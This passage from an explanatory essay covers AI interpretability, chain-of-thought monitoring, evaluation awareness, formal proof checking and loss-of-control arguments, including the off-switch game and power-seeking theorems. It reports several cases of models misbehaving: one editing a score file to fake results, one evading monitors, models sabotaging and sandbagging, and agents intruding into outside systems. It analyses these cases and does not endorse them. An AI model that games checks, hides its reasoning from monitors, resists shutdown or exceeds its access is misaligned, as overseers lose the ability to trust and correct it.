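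In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a new way to read part of what goes on inside Anthropic's models. A language model works through its text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to, and the last layer's list yields a score for each possible next token. Gurnee and colleagues asked how a small change to the list at a middle layer would affect the final layer, at that token and at later ones. The answer for a single prompt would mix up two things, the model's general readiness to mention a concept and whatever it happened to be doing with the concept in that prompt. So they averaged over a thousand prompts:

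$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's list at the same token or a later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Multiplying a list from layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$ estimates what that list contributes to the final layer, and the model's own last step then converts the result into a ranking of words. The top-ranked words show what the model is disposed to output, even if the occasion never arises. Gurnee and colleagues call the tool the Jacobian lens because a table of derivatives like $J_\ell$ is called a Jacobian.

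They then changed the patterns they had read to test whether this affected the model's answers. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a case with an unstated intermediate step. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" before the answer, though neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replace that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answers 6. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because they show that changing the patterns changes the answer.

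The lens reads only a small part of the model. About 25 concepts are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations at any layer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. In its basic form, the lens also misses any concept that takes more than one token to express.

Some of what researchers can read in a model matters far more than its size suggests, so that 10 per cent is not the share of decisions they can explain. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens covers, typically 6 to 7 per cent of it, and the rest. Swapping the small part for that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the large part. When researchers suppressed the readable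 patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. The lens therefore seems most useful for problems that a model has to work through. It may be least useful for quick, well-practised judgements, which could easily include the rejection of the nurse's mortgage.

The words the lens shows also don't explain a model's decision by themselves. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" over the sentence in which it decided on the edit. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model was trying to make the numbers look plausible. That may well be right, but the people interpreting that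 one word could already see the edit. In another test, researchers had trained a model to sabotage code, and on ordinary programming requests the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud". They, too, knew what was wrong before they looked. Finding a fault that nobody planted, in a model whose output seems fine, would be a harder test.

Outside researchers have begun to check the work. Anthropic reports that Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. The work is a real advance on 2025, but it still falls well short of reliably detecting most problems.

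### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought can be read without special tools, and there is good reason to expect it to be informative. A model can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next. On a long problem, it can work around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, so difficult plans tend to show up in the text. OpenAI has found that the chain of thought helps it reduce misbehaviour in its models. But according to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper with several OpenAI researchers among its co-authors called this safeguard "fragile" as well as valuable.

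By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model, was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it got past OpenAI's monitors. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so it shows that Astra can do so but not that it tends to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text.

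On OpenAI's other measures, Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but a drop in flags is harder to interpret when the model's written reasoning also reveals less. To the extent that a monitor relies on that reasoning, it will then raise fewer flags even if the model's behaviour has not improved. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

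A model's design may also make its reasoning harder to monitor. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token, so more of the reasoning can happen without any text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique, take it further, and end up with models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.

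If a model's chain of thought shows it planning to falsify a result, that is a good reason to investigate. For now, though, a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers who cannot explain a model can still try to predict its behavior by testing it. This works best if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does outside. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it usually does, and developers then learn little about how it behaves outside the test.

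In a study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI put models into artificial scenarios that offered an opportunity to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. The models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being evaluated. Many of the scenarios would also have seemed odd to an attentive person, so the finding does not mean that models often suspect a test in ordinary conversations. It also covers only what the models wrote down. A model may recognize that a scenario is fake without mentioning it, or mention it and act no differently.

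Anthropic used the Jacobian lens to look for things a model had recognized but not written down. In its scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Some earlier Claude models had threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Before it had written anything, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed the patterns for these words and similar ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

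Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour may have depended in part on signs that the scene was staged. The experiment does not establish how the model would behave in a real office, because suppressing internal patterns puts a model into a state that ordinary use never would. A model is also not being deceptive when it notices that a story is implausible. But the unmodified model had a perfect record in this scenario, and a tester who saw only its answers would have trusted that record more than was warranted.

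### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced from roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include alternative proofs or consequences of one result, so there are more manuscripts than solved problems. On average, each result took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro.

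About 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which a proof consists of steps so small and explicit that a computer can check each one against fixed rules. The check is the same whether the proof comes from a person or from a model that nobody can explain, so mathematicians can rely on a theorem that passes before any of them understands why it is true. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

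The check covers only the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Let $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$. The claim that $p(x)$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$ is true because $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave ChatGPT a written proof with the wrong factorisation, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to put that argument into Lean. ChatGPT corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who took the successful check to mean that the written proof was correct would have been wrong.

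A similar problem arose with a more famous result, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced the proof in September 2026 and published a paper and Lean code, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two do not match. For instance, to bound a certain function, the paper uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. They say the Lean check does not show that the paper is right, though they do not claim it is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So a mathematician can reasonably believe the theorem and still distrust the explanation that came with it. A formal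 check also cannot establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

The manuscripts without a Lean version had no such protection. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on that manuscript, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unverified proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

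Proofs need checking even when OpenAI is confident in them. In February 2026, the company published attempts at ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such cases is hard to establish without expert review. After experts commented, the company thought at least five were probably right, but one it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

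Review takes time, even for specialists. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A colleague of the Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, and let five physicists decide when to release it. The physicists want to be convinced that it is correct first. Until then, nobody else can check it or learn from it.

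Mathematics is unusual in having a mechanical checker. Suppose an AI system produces a thousand-page case for merging two companies. Software can check the sums, and a lawyer can look up the contracts it cites, but no program can certify that the merger is a good idea. The results will take years to appear, and even then nobody will know how the companies would have done apart. The same is true of a decision to change a country's pension age or send troops abroad. The people who judge such advice also make mistakes, which makes it harder to decide how far a system should defer to them. Without a checker, they have to either follow the argument well enough to judge it or trust the system on its record.

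### Drugs, pilots and institutions

People often trust things because of their record. They take medicines whose mechanism doctors only partly understand, board aircraft flown by strangers and put their savings in banks they could not audit. Amodei himself lists economies and the development of the human brain among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Insisting on a full understanding of AI would hold it to a standard that people apply to almost nothing else.

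The objection is right that full understanding is too high a standard, but people have other grounds for trusting medicines, pilots and institutions. A drug company tests a medicine on patients like those who will take it, and the drug acts the same way whether or not a trial is under way. The next batch has the same composition. If side effects appear, doctors report them and the regulator can withdraw the drug. A pilot has passed examinations, flies beside a colleague who can take over, and will be on board if the plane crashes. An institution faces auditors, courts and rivals, and the people in it can object to an order or tell a journalist about it.

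AI systems meet some of these conditions. A model that has translated millions of ordinary letters, for readers who would have noticed nonsense, has a track record that few human translators could match. In some ways a model is easier to study than a pilot, because developers can run the same model a thousand times, change one detail of the situation, and look at some of its internal activity while it works. But the track record applies only to one model and one kind of task. Companies replace their models often, and success at translating letters gives little reason to let a system run a power grid.

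An AI system may behave well in a trial partly because it recognises that it is being tested, so the trial is weaker evidence of safety than a drug trial would be. A fault in a widely used model can also appear in thousands of workplaces on the same day, whereas one pilot's bad habit endangers only the planes that pilot flies. Unlike a pilot, an AI system does not share the physical danger its mistakes create. Nobody can yet establish, by examining a system's internal workings, whether it pursues what its developers intend.

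So the objection works well for a translation program, or for any limited job whose errors people soon notice and can correct, but much less well for an agent with wide permissions in an area where mistakes come to light years later. Amodei drew a similar line in 2025 when he explained that many financial and safety-critical businesses were not using these models because a few mistakes could do great harm and nobody could set firm limits on what the mistakes might be.

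The remaining condition depends less on the model than on the people around it. A hospital can stop using a suspect drug because it has others to prescribe. A benefits office that suspects a problem with its AI system may be unable to stop using it if it has let its trained staff go.

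## How a system could act against the people in charge of it

In active loss of control, an AI system would have to work against the people responsible for it and succeed, whereas the system in the benefits office does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: sufficient capability, a harmful propensity, and an environment that gives the system an opportunity.

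### Capability, propensity and surroundings

The capabilities a system could use include carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, evading monitoring and copying itself. Another is situational awareness, the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. A system would usually need more than one of these. If it copied itself to a rented server, for example, it would also have to pay the bill, pass the hosting company's identity checks and avoid detection, perhaps for months.

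In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems fell short of this. At the time, agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks. But the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so any such judgement soon becomes outdated. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after that judgement.

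A person can give a system a harmful propensity on purpose, as when someone with a grudge builds an agent to resist removal. Others may do so without malice, because they sincerely believe that people should have less control over AI. Bengio and colleagues add that some users are so attached to a chatbot that they may want its restrictions removed for the chatbot's sake. The more common worry is misalignment, in which a system has a harmful propensity that nobody intended.

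The AI's surroundings also matter: how critical the systems it deals with are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. The retailer's agent could reach live machines and had permission to delete them. If its password had only let it read the list of machines, an agent with the same propensity could only have recommended the deletions. A retailer that rents a model from another company can't retrain it, but it can choose what the agent's password allows. But wide permissions are much of what makes an agent useful, and a company whose competitors grant them will feel pressure to do the same.

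### Thirteen models and one score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure conditions like these in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They borrowed an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct needs a motive, the means and weak supervision. Their three factors are misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion.

The first two factors correspond roughly to propensity and capability in the *International AI Safety Report*. Monitoring evasion covers skills such as deception and situational awareness, which Bengio and colleagues count as capabilities. No factor covers the setting where a model is used, so a model gets the same overall score whether a shop uses it to answer customers or a utility uses it to run a power grid.

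Huang and colleagues divided the factors into 13 aspects and measured these with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. They then multiplied the three factor scores:

$$\text{overall score} = \text{motive} \times \text{capability} \times \text{evasion}$$

A model that scores 0.5 on every factor gets 0.125 overall, and a zero on any factor makes the overall score zero. The tests covered GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ten models from Chinese companies, including five from Alibaba. The overall scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17. A model that scores about 0.55 on each factor would get 0.17, which does not mean a 17 per cent chance of losing control.

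Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts behaviour by writing 20 scenarios with 20 variations each and running the models as agents in sealed simulations. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, then read the record of each run. A run counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and GPT-4.1 did not detect it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 13 models (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation fell to 0.57 when Huang and colleagues compared individual scenarios. Because 13 models is a small sample, the usual 95 per cent interval around 0.84 is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95, and it assumes that the five Alibaba models are unrelated to one another.

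The results give some support to treating capability and propensity as separate. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often. Most models readily recognised monitoring, with an average score of 0.71 for situational awareness, but far fewer acted against it. The average was 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Huang and colleagues also ran three Alibaba models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and scores for misaligned motive were 18 to 33 per cent higher when the models used it.

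It is less clear whether the failures show misalignment. In one scenario, the agent's standing instructions told it to hide a copy of some attack code before deleting the file it came from, and Alibaba's largest model did so. Obeying a bad instruction is closer to misuse than to misalignment. In another scenario, Gemini 3 Pro was running out of memory and shut down another agent's program. Its instructions had not ordered this, but they had described shutting rivals down as a common way to compete for resources.

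One of the two tests for curiosity, which counts towards misaligned motive, is also odd because it gives the model ambiguous requests and scores it as riskier the more often it asks what the user meant. Asking can be the safer behaviour, and the retailer would have wanted its agent to ask which machines were live. The score may help researchers choose which models to examine first, and Huang and colleagues used it to reduce one model's failure rate from 32 to 22 per cent through targeted training and monitoring. But it is weak evidence about what a model would do without a push.

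### How a system comes to pursue the wrong thing

Developers can reward the wrong thing, which researchers call goal misspecification. A developer who wants correct answers can't reward correctness directly when nobody has checked the answers, so the developer rewards answers that people judge to be correct. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which this kind of feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right but no better at being right. Wiener's bottle factory had the same flaw. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit gaps between what developers reward and what they want.

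An AI system can also pursue the wrong goal in a new situation even when the reward used in training was right, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Researchers in another experiment trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, with the coin in the same place in every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent could still use what it had learned about getting through a level, but it did not pursue the intended goal.

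A developer who checked the reward in the coin experiment would have found nothing wrong with it. The agent's behaviour in training would not have revealed the problem either, because going for the coin and going to its usual place looked the same there. Only a level with the coin somewhere else could show which one the agent had learned. Such a level is easy to think of, but developers of a system that advises on pensions may not know which of the many patterns in the training data to change in a test.

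Neither experiment produced a system that resisted anyone. The agent that ran to the wrong place would have stopped if someone had switched it off. The experiments alone are not enough reason to expect a system with a wrong goal to act against the people trying to correct it.

### Why different goals might lead to the same resistance

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot, if its designers took no special precautions, would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it win more games. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping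 one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

A system could act against the people in charge of it without hating people or valuing its own life. If the retailer's agent is trying to minimise the cloud bill over the coming year, an engineer who revokes its password on Tuesday ends the savings. An agent that could foresee this would have a reason to get a second password on Monday. The same would be true if its goal were to maximise sales or shorten delivery times.

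Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version of their proof, an agent can end up in one of four states: switched off, A, B or C. It can reach the last three only if it stays on. For every goal that ranks "off" highest, there are three others that differ only in swapping "off" with A, B or C, and under each of these the agent does best by staying on. If all such goals are equally likely, staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four. With 99 other states instead of three, it is best in 99 cases out of 100. Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for a broad class of formal environments, defining "power" as roughly the ability to achieve many different goals from the agent's current state.

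The proof counts possible goals, but developers don't pick goals at random. They train a system to be useful and discard versions that misbehave. The theorem also assumes agents that choose perfectly, which trained models don't. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár responded to the first point in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They considered only the goals that fit everything the agent was rewarded for in training. Several goals may fit equally well, as in the coin experiment. If the agent then faces a choice about shutdown that never came up in training, staying on may still serve most of the remaining goals. They proved this under simplifying assumptions, including that the agent acquires one of the goals that fit its training. For imperfect agents, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar tendencies arise under many other ways of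 making decisions.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that a rational agent's desires are random, and used decision theory to work out which choices it would favour. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that leave it more options later. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

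This partly agrees with Turner and colleagues, since an agent that is switched off has no further options. But more resources do not always mean more options. An agent that seized a data centre might provoke people into cutting off its access to everything else. A bias can also be real but small. If an agent has a hundred courses of action and is twice as likely as chance to choose a particular one, it will still choose it only 2 per cent of the time.

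David Thorstad, also a philosopher, raised a further difficulty in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). Even if a theorem establishes that some kind of power is useful for most goals, much more is needed to show that an agent would take enough power to disempower humanity. Money is useful for almost anything a person might want, yet most people do not rob banks. The usual reply is that most people would be caught and many have a conscience, whereas a sufficiently capable system might have no reason to fear being caught and might lack a conscience. This reply is fair, but it assumes two of the three conditions that the argument was supposed to make likely.

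The argument is strongest for agents that pursue a long-term goal in the outside world and can recognize what might get in the way. It hardly applies to a model that drafts one letter and stops, because nothing it could do afterward would improve the letter. Developers could reduce the danger by keeping tasks short and limited, though companies increasingly want agents that can run a project for weeks. The theorems cannot establish how often a trained system would resist. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, power-seeking and self-preservation varied considerably from model to model. That variation fits better with a tendency that training can strengthen or weaken than with one that every capable system must have.

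### The off-switch game

A system might also have a reason to accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the retailer's agent is considering deleting a group of machines. It puts the probability that they are disused at 0.6, in which case deleting them is worth +10 to the retailer. With probability 0.4 they are live, and deleting them is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

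$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

If the agent defers to an engineer who always judges correctly, she approves the good deletion and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The agent does better by leaving the decision to the person in charge, even though she may switch it off, because she has information that it lacks.

Now suppose she errs with probability $e$, whether the machines are disused or live. She approves a good deletion with probability $1-e$ and lets a bad one through with probability $e$. Deferring is then worth

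$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) + 0.4 \times (-10) \times e = 6 - 10e.$$

At $e = 0.2$, the value of waiting for the engineer's decision is 4, twice the value of acting at once. At $e = 0.4$ the two values are equal, and above that the agent serves the retailer better by acting without her. If she decided by tossing a coin, the value of waiting would fall to 1.

An overseer who doesn't understand what a system is doing makes more mistakes, which gives the system less reason to defer. This is true even though the agent in the game has no goal except the retailer's good. So besides depriving people of warning, the opacity of AI systems can make it better, by people's own standards, for a system to ignore them.

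More generally, if the agent thinks it is right with probability $p$ and the payoffs are the same, deferring is better than acting when the overseer's error rate $e$ is less than $1 - p$, the agent's estimate of its own error rate. An agent that is 95 per cent sure has reason to defer only to someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time, so the more confident a system is, the more accurate its overseer must be for it to have reason to defer.

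That would be harmless if the confidence were always justified. Suppose the agent believes that $p$ is 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and the engineer errs 10 per cent of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts. With the true figure, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.

The two kinds of error may not be equally common. An official who approves everything never blocks a good decision, but she also never stops a bad one. Deferring to her is worth $6 - 4 = 2$, the same as acting without her, so her approval is a formality, as it may be in the benefits office.

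The model assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the agent's payoff. If waiting reduced it by 1, the agent would stop deferring at an error rate of 0.3. The model also assumes that the agent can't influence the overseer's judgement, though systems that learn to convince their evaluators can. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent values what the overseer values. Suppose instead that the agent gains 10 from every deletion, whether or not the machines are live, and that a perfect engineer would approve 60 per cent of deletions. Acting is then worth 10 to the agent and deferring only 6, so it has no reason to consult her.

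Designers might hope to avoid this by making the system uncertain about what people want. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that this can fail if they specify the possible goals incorrectly. If the true goal is not among those the system considers, it may find no relevant information in an instruction to shut down. The off-switch game thus explains why a well-designed system could accept correction, but not how to build one.

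### How likely experts think it is

Experts disagree about every step of this. According to Bengio and colleagues, some think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider human extinction plausible. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

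The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. It conducted the latest in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The main question on extreme risk is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the 2023 wording quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. In the latest round they were 10 per cent and 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent at least a 25 per cent chance.

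Answers shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift can move the median from 5 to 10. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

The figures also don't measure loss of control. They would include a dictator permanently subjugating everyone else with obedient AI systems, which is misuse, but exclude an AI system that escaped control and did ruinous but bearable damage. Public discussion sometimes narrows the question further by leaving out disempowerment. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI, told TVW that the median view was roughly a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all".

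Wording affects the answers too. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the 2023 survey, found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was phrased. The median answer was 10 per cent when the question asked specifically about human inability to control advanced AI, twice the median for the general question. The specific outcome can't be more likely than the general one, because every catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI.

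AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and about one in ten replied. The survey team thinks the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less at those venues than they used to. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered the same question, and their average answer was about 50 per cent.

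*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, though a catastrophic outcome could mean a loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. None of the five was called "loss of control".

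Researchers also have trouble forecasting AI on questions other than extinction. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, the date was 2098.

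## How AI could outpace institutions and make decisions people no longer follow

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense has four requirements, and it can fail at any of them even if no AI system resists. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need a wide enough range of responses to deal with whatever their surroundings produce. And the parts they rely on must pursue compatible goals.

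An office heating system shows all four requirements. To keep the rooms at 20 degrees, someone has to be able to set the target temperature and change it. The thermometer, controller and boiler have to work, and they have to respond often enough to keep up with changes in temperature. The boiler needs enough power to heat the rooms in a blizzard. And there can't be an air conditioner in the same room set to 17 degrees, because it would work against the heating.

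Speed mainly damages the feedback loop in which institutions gather information and act on it, because the faster things change, the sooner that information goes out of date. For example, a political party that relies on a poll from months ago, which was accurate at the time, may stop campaigning in a district where a scandal has since turned voters against the party.

A high volume of demands can use up an institution's capacity to respond. An agency that can easily answer one freedom of information request may miss the legal deadline if a thousand arrive together, and AI makes it easy to send that many. Chin and colleagues mention courts, which now have to check evidence that is very easy to fake, and a large online archive of research papers. The archive kept control by no longer accepting survey articles in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them.

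Complexity makes it harder to set goals and to keep the parts of a system working together. A company may adopt a strategic plan from an AI adviser whose reasoning nobody can fully explain. If the adviser favours what is easy to measure, such as revenue or market share, the company's official goals can drift from what its directors value, even if no single decision is clearly wrong. Parts can also clash in ways nobody planned. Two booksellers on Amazon once used pricing programs that reacted to each other's prices and together pushed the price of one book above $23 million.

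Loss of control is a matter of degree. A delivery company that loses one lorry can send another, and it loses control of its deliveries only if something like an earthquake stops most of its drivers at once. By one estimate Chin and colleagues cite, three AI companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in late 2025, so a fault at one of them could halt deliveries at many firms at the same time.

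### When the response comes too late

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that some harm doubles every 6 hours and people take 48 hours to stop it. It doubles eight times in that period, so it grows by a factor of

$$2^{48/6} = 2^8 = 256.$$

If a harm doubled every 6 hours and institutions took 48 hours to respond, it would grow 256-fold. If they could respond in 24 hours, it would grow only 16-fold. But if the harm doubled every 3 hours and they took 48 hours, it would grow more than 65,000-fold. Real harms do not keep doubling like this, because they run out of victims or machines, and many do not spread at all. The calculation only shows why a response time that is fast enough for one process can be far too slow for a faster one.

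The 48 hours also have to include the time before anyone notices, which can be much the longest part. In a case involving OpenAI's agents and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the dates were:

- 18 June 2026: the access to the portal takes place.
- August 2026: OpenAI learns of it.
- 10 September 2026: the Australian government is told.

OpenAI therefore took at least six weeks to find out, and the government learned of the access 12 weeks after it happened. These dates do not show how much harm was done, and intrusions by human hackers can also go unnoticed for months. But even an off switch that works in a second is no help while the people affected do not know they need it, which in this case lasted 12 weeks. Wiener feared something close to this in 1960. Better monitoring could have helped OpenAI find out sooner, and a strict duty to report could have shortened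 the further delay before the government knew.

### Ten thousand actions and five hundred checks

A second illustration is a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day and whose staff review 500 of them, or 5 per cent. If the number of actions grows eightfold, to 80,000, and the staff review 10 per cent more, or 550, they cover only about 0.7 per cent. If 20 actions are harmful each day in both cases, and the staff choose which actions to review at random, their chance of seeing at least one harmful action falls from about 64 per cent to about 13 per cent.

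Staff can do much better than this by choosing what to review. They might check every deletion and skip harmless searches. But they have to know in advance which actions are dangerous, and that is harder when they can't follow the system's reasons.

Anthropic has given a figure of about 30,000 agents running at once. If each agent made one decision an hour that took a person two minutes to review, 1,000 people would have to be reviewing at all times. Few companies would pay for that many reviewers, so the rest would have to let software check most decisions or leave most of them unchecked.

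Software developers have already had to make this choice. They normally submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

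The developers roughly reached the goal in the tenth month, when the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

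The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so the number without human review grew about ninefold.

It is less clear whether this did any damage. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Conditions were also unusually favourable to AI, since the company set no limit on how much its developers could use the tools. Still, the company's measure of success counted the extra output but not the loss of human review, so a manager who relied on it alone would have seen only an improvement.

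### Code that its author cannot explain

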